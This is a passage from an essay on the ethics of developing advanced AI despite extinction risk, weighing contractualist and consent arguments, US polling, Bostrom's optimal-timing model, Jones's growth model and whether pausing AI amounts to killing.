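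A contractualist would not let a developer justify risking someone's life by pointing out that billions of others will be slightly richer. The developer would have to show that the risk is acceptable from that person's own point of view.

Contractualists disagree about how to do this when nobody knows who will come to harm. The *ex ante* form of the view looks at each person's prospects beforehand. The *ex post* form looks at the complaints of those who end up worst off. Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante form, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of what happens to the rest. Rüger scores a healthy life at 10, a life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0:

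| | Vaccine that paralyses a leg | Vaccine that sometimes fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each child's prospects beforehand | 8 | 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 |
| Expected deaths | 0 | 1,000 |
| Worst-off child afterwards | 8 | 0 |

Ex ante contractualists choose the vaccine that sometimes fails, because they can tell every child that it gave her better prospects. Ex post contractualists choose the one that paralyses a leg, because some children will almost certainly die if given the other vaccine, and a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg.

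Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but thinks it is wrong. Suppose a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots and kills Zeta, whose glass is thin, or shoots at the other 25, whose thick glass would crack and injure them, reducing their lives from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists say you should save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is behind the thin glass, each hostage's prospects are slightly better if the villain kills whoever is there (about 9.62 against 9.52), so under the ex ante form of contractualism you should let him kill that person. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether you can see through the glass.

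This dispute matters less for extinction. In the vaccine case, each child will very probably live, although some child will almost certainly die. With extinction, either everyone dies or nobody does, so the chance that someone dies equals the chance that you do. If the risk is 10%, you can complain under the ex ante form about a 10% chance of death, and under the ex post form about actually dying, in an outcome that has a 10% chance of happening. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, discounts ex post complaints by how unlikely they are to arise, which makes the two complaints equally strong. Without some discount, the mere possibility of a death would outweigh almost any smaller benefit, and even flying planes over towns would be ruled out.

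Curran's own example shows that contractualism can also be lenient. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million chance of an AI disaster that would kill them all, and the research would halve that chance. On average the research saves 50 lives, but it lowers each resident's risk by only one in two million. Curran argues that such tiny reductions give people very weak claims under any form of contractualism.

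The same reasoning would help a developer who believed that the extinction risk was one in a million. An expected-value calculation would still count heavily against that developer, but each person would have only a slight complaint. At a 10% risk, each person has a serious complaint. But contractualists give eight billion people with that complaint no more weight than one, which will seem incomplete to anyone who thinks endangering everyone is worse than endangering one person.

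### Why nobody can ask everyone

People can make a dangerous act permissible by agreeing to it. A surgeon may cut a patient open because the patient has given informed consent, which means the surgeon explained the risks and the patient agreed when he could have refused.

In a 2006 paper that Häggström cites, Hansson explained why informed consent doesn't transfer easily from the clinic to large projects. Giving everyone affected a veto would let one person stop a railway or a power station, but without a veto the procedure isn't informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström adds that if every person could block any project that affected them, the technological progress behind most of our wealth would stop. Under such a rule, advanced AI would need agreement from eight billion people, including infants. But the rule would also forbid railways, so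 the lack of individual consent can't be what is specially wrong with building AI.

Häggström still thinks AI companies need consent from the population as a whole, because their plans would upend work and most of the rest of society even if nobody died. He thinks collective consent would require democratic elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who understood the subject. In August 2025, he wrote that neither condition was being met.

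By autumn 2026 American candidates were at least arguing about AI, although *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres were prominent in the major races. But Americans make up less than 5% of the people at risk, and they can't consent for the rest. Collective consent to an extinction risk would require some agreement between governments.

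It is also unclear how much risk a majority may accept on behalf of people who vote no. A town can't vote to play Russian roulette with a resident's life. But voters do approve risks that everyone shares, such as higher speed limits, and an extinction risk would fall on the majority too. Democracies have also exposed unwilling people to much greater dangers through conscription. About 2.5% of the 16 million Americans who served in the Second World War died, many of them conscripts. That death rate is about a quarter of the risk Hubinger describes, and most voters thought the war was necessary.

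### What the polls found

No country has held a vote on superintelligence, but pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in the weeks around Jacob Coxon's resignation. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette that defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four statements about what American AI companies should do. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, covers a poll about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports an earlier survey. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it had an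 interest in the result.

| Pollster | When | Who answered | What it asked about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe | Just under two-thirds in favour | Future of Life Institute |
| Data for Progress | Published September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | A bill to pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence for good | 68% in favour, 25% against | Common Dreams |
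| Bryson Gillette | Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% against | Mousicos |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30, 2026 | US adults | Which of four statements came closest to their view | 30% "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated"; 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AP-NORC | Published October 8, 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Ortutay and Sanders |

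Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Data for Progress asked people to support or oppose a single bill that combined a pause and a ban, and 68% supported it. Only 30% wanted to stop AI when Quinnipiac let people choose between stopping it and slowing it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports a September 2026 poll, also concludes that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

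The word "superintelligence" also varies in meaning. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines it to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. That threshold is much lower than Bryson Gillette's, and the bill might cover systems that many of its supporters would want to keep.

Poll results make it hard to argue that Americans have tacitly consented to the risk, although answering a poll is neither consent nor refusal. Only 8% told AP-NORC that AI was moving too slowly, as accelerationists believe. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

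Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept "some risk of death in exchange for immortality". The polls on whether AI is moving too fast don't refute him, because respondents weren't asked about living forever. But their answer would depend heavily on how large the risk was, and developers can't promise immortality.

Even if Decker is right about what people would say, they haven't said it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A surgeon may act on what an unconscious patient would have wanted because she can't ask him, but the public can be asked. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) discusses an argument that people choosing for others should follow those others' attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise choose cautiously. If that argument is sound, a developer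 who is happy to gamble may not assume that everyone else is.

### Replies from the developers' side

Defenders of AI development point out that nobody voted on electricity, cars or the internet either. This is mostly true, though voters have sometimes had a say. In November 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. In 1998, Swiss voters rejected strict limits on genetic engineering by about two to one. People can also change their minds about most inventions later, as they did when they introduced seat belts and speed limits after many people had died in crashes, but nobody would be left to do that after an extinction.

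A defender may add that developers work within the law, under governments that people elected. In the United States, President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. But an election decides hundreds of questions at once, so it is weak evidence that voters agree with the winner on any one of them. On AI there is evidence that they disagree, since Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapprove of how Trump has handled it. People in other countries could not vote in that election.

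A harder point to answer is that nobody has consented to going without advanced AI either. Suppose advanced AI would give a dying woman a 50% chance of being cured and living twenty more years, but would give a healthy boy a 10% chance of losing seventy years. Her expected gain is ten years, and his expected loss is seven. If we compare their complaints individually, as contractualists do, her complaint against a ban is stronger than his complaint against going ahead, so giving him a veto would let the weaker complaint prevail.

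But most people think a claim not to be endangered is stronger than a claim to be helped. If the woman needed a kidney, she would not be entitled to force the boy to undergo an operation with a 10% chance of killing him, even though the expected gains and losses would be the same. It is harder to say whether stopping other people from developing her cure is merely a failure to help her.

Finally, developers share the danger, since an AI that killed everyone would kill them and their children too. This removes the complaint that they treat other people as less important than themselves, as a factory owner does when he lives upstream and poisons the river. But accepting a risk to your own life doesn't give you a right to impose it on others. The taxi driver would also have died in the crash, and he would still have wronged his passengers if he had jumped the bridge while they slept.

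Developers also don't share the rewards equally. Anthropic's staff and investors could become extremely rich, while the farmer in Niger faces the same chance of death for a much smaller and less certain gain.

Sharing a risk can also reassure people by showing that the person who shares it believes it is low. Passengers relax when they see the pilot board the plane, because they assume he wouldn't fly if he thought one flight in ten ended in a crash. Hubinger shares the risk from AI, but he has said publicly that he thinks the chance of disaster is higher than one in ten.

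## Whether the possible benefits justify the risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the strongest attempt so far to justify the risk by the possible benefits. It argues that building superintelligence fairly soon could be worth even a high risk. Bostrom thinks humanity is roughly in the position of people who are sure to die if they stay where they are, and who might therefore board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. The argument shocked many readers of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which did much to persuade people that AI could cause extinction.

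### Risky surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient will probably live only a few more months. He may die on the operating table, but if he survives he will have many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than the one some critics make to Russian roulette, because a man who plays Russian roulette was in no danger until he picked up the gun.

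Everyone alive has a fatal condition, because ageing will kill us if nothing else does first. Bostrom expects superintelligence to find cures for all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He is talking about the deaths of individual people, so he doesn't need to claim that humanity is more likely to go extinct without superintelligence than with it.

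His argument relies on a person-affecting view, which holds that outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, lives that would exist only because of our choice also count. The person-affecting view is clearly appealing in some cases. For example, a couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, because no child exists to be wronged. Decker adds that we can't sensibly ask what the people born in a world without advanced AI would want, because even the slightest change in the moment of conception produces a different person.

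But that fact also creates a problem for the view. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a country that uses up its resources, so that people two centuries later have much worse lives. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so none of those later people would have existed without it. On a strict person-affecting view, the policy is worse for nobody, yet most of us think the country did something wrong. Bostrom adopts the view to see what follows from it, without defending it against such cases, and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

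### How the calculation works

Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, typical of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. Someone who always faced that chance would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

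Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the average person's remaining life only to 60 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

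The general formula also allows for life getting better. Let m<sub>0</sub> be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m<sub>1</sub> the chance with it, and let q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> be the quality of a year of life in each case. The average remaining life lasts 1/m years, so it is worth q/m. Launching is better if (1 − x) × q<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>1</sub> is greater than q<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>0</sub>, which means that

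x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>) / (q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>).

If life became both longer and twice as good, the limit would rise from 97% to 98.6%, or from 33% to 67% in the more modest case.

At Evan Hubinger's figure of 10%, the argument works with far less than the 1,400 years that many readers find fanciful. An average gain of four and a half years would be enough, since 0.9 × 44.5 is just over 40. A one in 300 chance of living for 1,400 years would also do, even if superintelligence otherwise did nothing for anyone's health. Sceptics therefore can't dismiss the calculation just because they doubt immortality. A better objection is that it compares launching now with never launching, when most critics want developers to wait until the technology is safer.

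### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. People should then wait as long as another year of research lowers the risk by more than the chance that they will die during that year and miss a launch they would have survived. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by about two percentage points. Bostrom puts the yearly chance of dying at 2.5%, and a launch has an 80% chance of success, so the chance of dying that year and missing a successful launch is also about 2%. The gain and loss from waiting are therefore nearly equal, and the best delay is only eight months.

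The best delay is longest when research reduces the risk neither very fast nor very slowly. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, but 3.9 years when it removes half. If research removes only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting lowers the risk so little.

He then changes how much the extra years are worth. People may care less about later years, so he discounts them by 3% a year. They may also value additional years less and less. Few of us would accept a coin toss that either doubled our remaining life or killed us, even though our average remaining lifespan would be the same as if we didn't play. The delays in the table below are Bostrom's, calculated by assuming that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

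| What the calculation includes | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best delay if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| The same discount, with life twice as good afterwards | 72% | None | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
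| The same again, with extra years worth less and less | 61% | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting cuts the limit by more than half, because most of the 1,400 years lie so far ahead that they hardly count. The discounted limits are still far above any risk that Aaronson or Compton was willing to accept. Substantial risk also remains after the waits. On the assumptions in the last row, a developer who started with a 50% risk would launch when it had fallen to about 21%.

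Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a sufficiently capable system but haven't yet released it, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. The best plan is to pause for about nine months when it arrives. If developers could also choose how soon to build it, they should build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at the end of that pause would still be about 10%.

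Some people would gain more from haste than others. If superintelligence gave everyone 20 extra years, an old woman with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, but a child with 70 years left should accept at most 22%. Bostrom therefore argues that anyone who gives priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The conclusion changes if a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life, because the young then have the stronger claim. Bostrom replies that extra years in old age seem unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

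One of Bostrom's simplifications makes waiting look much more harmful than it is. He converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. The real rate is lower because most people who have 40 years left will die near the end of them. With the real rate, someone who faced a 20% risk falling by a tenth each year should wait roughly a decade, until the risk reached about 6%, instead of launching after eight months at 19%. At a starting risk of 10%, Bostrom's formula implies launching immediately, but the real death rate implies waiting four or five years. The correction doesn't change the 97% limit, which depends only on the 40-year average, but it removes much of the case for hurry.

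### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom warns that a real pause could be much worse than the ideal one in his model. If governments imposed it too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, and AI could then advance explosively once the pause ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require a powerful surveillance system, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

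He looks most favourably on a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends on its own when a rival catches up. But he notes that only months separate the leading developers. He thinks an international ban is the most likely to become permanent, though it might avoid some of the dangers of a ban by one government.

These are reasonable worries, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, and critics could list just as many ways racing ahead might go wrong. He acknowledges that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

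### What the patients want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and says the thought of policymakers reading Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares. He points out that in Bostrom's model, launching immediately is sometimes the best choice even at a 95% risk. This holds only on the assumption that safety research achieves nothing, so that waiting would be useless.

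Häggström's more serious complaint is that Bostrom counts people's years of life but ignores most of their wishes. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, as is Decker's opposite view that everyone would take some such gamble. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

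When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. He said the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the odds. He added that concern for relatives could favor either delay or haste, because grandparents might delay a launch for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren might hurry it for their grandparents' sake. He said the desire for the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

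That last reply concedes too much, because people alive now can want humanity to outlive them, and extinction would frustrate that wish. A person-affecting view can count the wish without giving any weight to people who may never be born. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar point when he said that considering existing people is quite different from assuming that they don't care about the future. He called the stance behind the model "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He added that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and we would probably not be here.

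Bostrom answered that governments already care little about people in future millennia, or even about living people in other countries. Another participant cited a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked in the simplest way did not find extinction uniquely bad. But the study also found that many more people did when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. People may show little concern for the future in everyday life and still care enough for it to matter when the future is at stake.

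Even a little concern for future generations changes the model's results. One reader recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from about 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. In every case the reader examined, the delay was at least four years.

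Even if people cared only about their own lifespans, a higher life expectancy wouldn't show that a policy is acceptable. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris imagined a lottery in which doctors kill a healthy person, chosen at random, whenever his organs would save two patients. Everyone could expect to live longer, but most people think the scheme would be monstrous. Bostrom's formula doesn't distinguish such a scheme from a medical breakthrough, since he notes that x can stand for the share of people who die as well as the chance that everyone does. He accepts that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and he has suggested that there may be reasons to judge a lottery of deliberate killing differently from allowing technology to advance. There probably are, because an AI developer doesn't use anyone's death as a means. But once he appeals to such reasons,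 he also has to consider those against launching, including people's right not to be exposed to danger.

### If the benefit were mostly wealth

Developers promise prosperity as well as cures. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk that prosperity would justify. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In his model, people can use AI for as long as they like, then stop for good and keep what they have gained.

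Economists infer how much people value their lives from what they pay to avoid danger. On Jones's figures, an American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Using AI for one more year adds 10% to consumption, and a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, so AI is worth using at first. But as people grow richer, they value additional goods less and staying alive more. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected gain and loss are then equal.

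How soon they get there depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma:

| Gamma | Value of a second doubling of consumption, compared with the first | Best time to go on using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | Half | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
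| 3 | A quarter | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

Economists use all three values of gamma, so a modest disagreement about how much people enjoy being rich changes the acceptable chance of extinction from one in three to one in 50. The size of the yearly risk matters just as much. If it were 2% instead of 1%, the first year's expected loss would be 12% and the gain would still be 10%, so people should never start.

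Under the same assumptions, if gamma is 2, a single gamble with Hubinger's 10% risk is worth taking only if it makes everyone at least three times richer. If gamma is 3, no amount of wealth is enough. A developer who believes the risk is 10% therefore has a weak case if prosperity is the only benefit she can offer.

Longer lives justify the risk much better than extra goods do, because extra years lose their value more slowly and are the same kind of thing that extinction would take away. Bostrom notes that the risk worth taking rises greatly when Jones lets AI reduce death rates as well. But the answer still depends on what else people could do. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to include pausing while researchers make AI safer. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, which revealed cases in which pausing was best.

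### Whether it matters when we die

Decker goes further than Bostrom by denying that extinction is special. He argues that we are all going to die, so extinction merely rearranges deaths "which were already going to happen". He also thinks that death does not matter to the dead, because they experience nothing. The Greek philosopher Epicurus held much the same view 2,300 years ago.

If Decker is right, however, his reason for building advanced AI fails, because someone who loses nothing by dying at 40 instead of 80 also gains nothing by living to 1,400. Decker could reply that living people fear death and would be glad to escape it, but they also fear dying next year, and he would have to count that fear too.

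Most philosophers who think death is bad for us follow Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1970 that it is bad because it deprives us of the life we would otherwise have had. On this account the timing of a death matters a great deal, which is why we mourn a child differently from a man of 95. Similarly, no court accepts as a defence to murder that the victim would have died eventually. If eight billion people with an average of 40 years left all died tomorrow, they would lose 320 billion years of life in total. A 10% chance of that is an expected loss of 32 billion years.

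Extinction would also be worse for us than the same number of separate deaths. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Their own lives would be no shorter, yet he thought most of us would be appalled and would lose interest in much of what we do, such as looking for a cure for cancer or writing a book. If he is right, how well our own lives go depends partly on other people surviving us, and Decker is wrong to treat extinction as a reshuffling of individual deaths.

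### Whether a good case would remove blame

A developer who wants to rely on Bostrom's argument has to apply it to her own decision. The 97% limit applies to a choice between superintelligence now and never, which no single company can make. At most, she can make superintelligence arrive sooner. At the real death rate, bringing it forward by a year would save less than 0.8% of the people now alive. If the risk of extinction were already 10%, that benefit would justify raising it by only about 0.6 percentage points, even if survivors gained 1,400 years of life. If she thinks hurrying by a year adds more risk than that, the argument gives her a reason not to hurry.

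She also has to believe that the benefits will reach most people and that those who survive will be glad they did. Bostrom assigns life after superintelligence a positive value in his formula, but one critic on LessWrong pointed out that a few powerful people might use superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom also admits that a much longer delay could be justified if medicine can defeat ageing without superintelligence, but he never estimates how likely that is.

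She also needs a moral premise that Bostrom doesn't supply. He told Kulveit that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance" and saw it as one part of a more complex view. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and forget the qualifications, and Bostrom admitted this was plausible. Häggström finds the qualifications infuriating because they let Bostrom disown conclusions that others may act on. This criticism is unfair to a philosopher exploring an assumption, but it would apply to a developer who treated the assumption as proven.

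If the case holds up despite all this, she is justified and not to blame. If it fails, her good faith can still excuse her. Someone who studied the evidence honestly and overestimated what AI would do for medicine made a factual mistake, which we usually excuse. Deciding that the people she endangered were not entitled to a say is harder to excuse, unless we agree with Rosen and Zimmerman that moral ignorance excuses people just as factual ignorance does.

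Good faith also requires her to follow Bostrom's argument when it becomes expensive. He advises developers to be ready to slow down just before release, when they would be closest to an enormous profit. If she quotes him on speed and then refuses to pause, she doesn't really accept his reasoning. The benefits also can't justify any danger that she could have removed at a reasonable price. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) considers how much to spend on making AI safer. In his work on that question, Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3%.

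Someone can act justifiably and still owe compensation to others. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong, but he owes the owner for the damage. Developers who risked everyone's life for the sake of longer and healthier lives would owe something similar to the people they endangered if they succeeded. For example, a farmer in Niger who had faced the same risk as the developers' shareholders could fairly demand the medicine that was meant to justify that risk.

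## Whether slowing AI down is itself killing

If advanced AI would save lives, people who delay it may also be culpable for deaths. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that letting people die by preventing an AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". He seems to stand by this, since in January 2026 his firm reposted a podcast episode about the manifesto, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), with a link to the full text.

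Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work, makes a more careful argument:

1. Advanced AI would save or greatly improve the lives of billions of people now alive.
2. Delaying it would therefore do them grave harm, because many would die waiting.
3. The delay would reduce extinction risk too little to make up for this.
4. Therefore we should not delay.

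Barnett illustrates the third premise with a ten-year pause that halves an extinction risk of 2%. He expects about 68 million deaths a year during that decade. If AI would have prevented all of them, the pause would lead to the deaths of 680 million people, or 8.3% of humanity, in order to lower everyone's chance of death by one percentage point. But he says a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points would clearly be worthwhile.

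But Barnett doubts that any such bargain is available. He thinks that extinction is very unlikely, and that engineers made aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics safe by using them widely and fixing what went wrong. That method works only if people survive the early failures, and those who fear extinction doubt that they would. Barnett admits that his case depends largely on the risk being low.

### Killing and letting die

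The host of the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* puts the accusation more mildly than Andreessen does: if superintelligence really can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is "essentially letting people die". Most people think letting someone die is usually less bad than killing them.

In 1984, Philippa Foot compared two cases. In one, you are driving to save five people from a rising tide and can't stop to help a sixth, who dies. In the other, the sixth is trapped on the road, and you can reach the five only by driving over him. Either way one person dies and five live, but most people think you may drive on in the first case and must stop in the second. Foot explained the difference by arguing that our right not to be harmed by others is usually stronger than our right to their help.

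James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. He imagined a man who drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while the man watches. The second man seems just as bad as the first. Consequentialists agree with Rachels. Their opponents reply that the bath cases show only that letting someone die can *sometimes* be as bad as killing, for example when the motive is vile and a rescue would require no sacrifice.

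For a consequentialist, only outcomes matter, so we should compare how many people would die if AI were delayed and if it weren't. Calling delay murder doesn't change either number. The label matters only to people who think killing is worse than letting die, so Andreessen has to persuade them that delaying AI is a way of killing.

### Stopping someone else's rescue

A researcher who quits an AI company has only stopped helping. Few people would say that a scientist who retires a year before she would have cured cancer has killed the patients she would have saved. When a critic used this example against Barnett, he replied that a government ban is different. If a gunman stops a surgeon from operating and the patient dies, the gunman has harmed the patient, even though he didn't cause the illness.

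Barnett is right that forbidding AI development by law is an act. Supporters of such a law can't say they merely failed to help, since police and courts would stop people who wanted to continue. They owe a justification to anyone who would have lived if development had continued.

But stopping a rescue isn't always killing. In 1993 Jeff McMahan imagined a person who jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. If an enemy drags the net away, he kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves it himself to catch two other people, he only lets the jumper die. A ban on AI is like the enemy's act in that it interferes with other people's work. But the cures it would delay don't exist yet, so it is more like forbidding someone to make a net than pulling one away.

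Neither the surgeon nor the firefighter endangers anyone else, whereas supporters of a pause think AI does. Suppose the surgeon's equipment has a one in ten chance of blowing up the hospital and everyone in it. A police officer who stops the operation knows the patient will die, but hardly anyone would say he murdered her. If the chance of an explosion were one in a billion, he would have no good reason to interfere. So a ban can be justified even though it is an act, but only if the danger is serious enough.

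Governments can't avoid this comparison by doing nothing. In a 2005 paper on capital punishment, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that the distinction between acts and omissions means little for a state, because a state always chooses one set of rules over another. If they are right, a government is responsible for the danger if it permits advanced AI and for the lost cures if it bans it.

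### Whether "murder" is the right word

A senator who votes to pause AI doesn't want any patient to die. Her plan would still succeed if doctors found the same cures without advanced AI, so by Duff's test of failure she isn't killing on purpose. But under the Model Penal Code killing knowingly is also murder, and a senator who shared Andreessen's confidence in AI might be certain that people would die because of her vote. Most supporters of a pause aren't that confident, and even one who was could argue that the pause would save more people than it killed.

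Governments already hold back new medicines until they have been tested, and some patients die waiting. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. If it had been a safe cure for a deadly disease, patients would have died because of her caution, but we would call that a mistake rather than killing. Economists such as Sam Peltzman have argued since the 1970s that American drug rules do more harm than good. Their argument is a reason to change the rules, but it doesn't make the regulators murderers.

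Fortune (2023) responded to the manifesto by asking about "the lives that AI could just as theoretically end". If people who delay AI can be murderers without wanting anyone dead, then so can people who release an AI that kills. Andreessen can avoid this conclusion only because he thinks the danger is imaginary. A developer who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% can't make Andreessen's accusation without being open to a worse one.

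### How much safety a year of delay must buy

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Suppose that advanced AI would have prevented all those deaths, and that delaying it by a year delays this benefit by a year. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay breaks even in lives if it reduces extinction risk by

62 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.0076, or about 0.76 percentage points.

This slightly overstates what the delay must achieve, because people who die during the wait would have lived only if the launch had gone well. If the risk is 10%, the corrected figure is just under 0.7. Bostrom calculates his optimal delays by repeating much the same comparison as the risk falls.

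A developer who believes the risk is 10% should therefore favour a one-year delay if she expects it to remove about a thirteenth of that risk. For the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who put the risk at 0.12%, removing all of it would justify a delay of at most about two months. People who accept this arithmetic can therefore still disagree about a pause.

The break-even figure changes a great deal with the assumptions:

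| What AI would do | What we count | Break-even cut in risk for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent every death | Lives | 0.76 points |
| Prevent half of all deaths | Lives | 0.38 points |
| Prevent a tenth of all deaths | Lives | 0.08 points |
| Prevent every death, with cures arriving only three months later because of the delay | Lives | 0.19 points |
| Give each person it saves 15 more years | Years of life | 0.28 points |
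| Let everyone live another 1,400 years | Years of life | 0.76 points |
| Prevent every death | Lives, including 130 billion future people | 0.04 points |

In these figures, a death caused by a ban counts the same as a death from extinction. Someone who thinks a ban only lets people die, and that killing is ten times worse than letting die, would need to divide the figures by ten.

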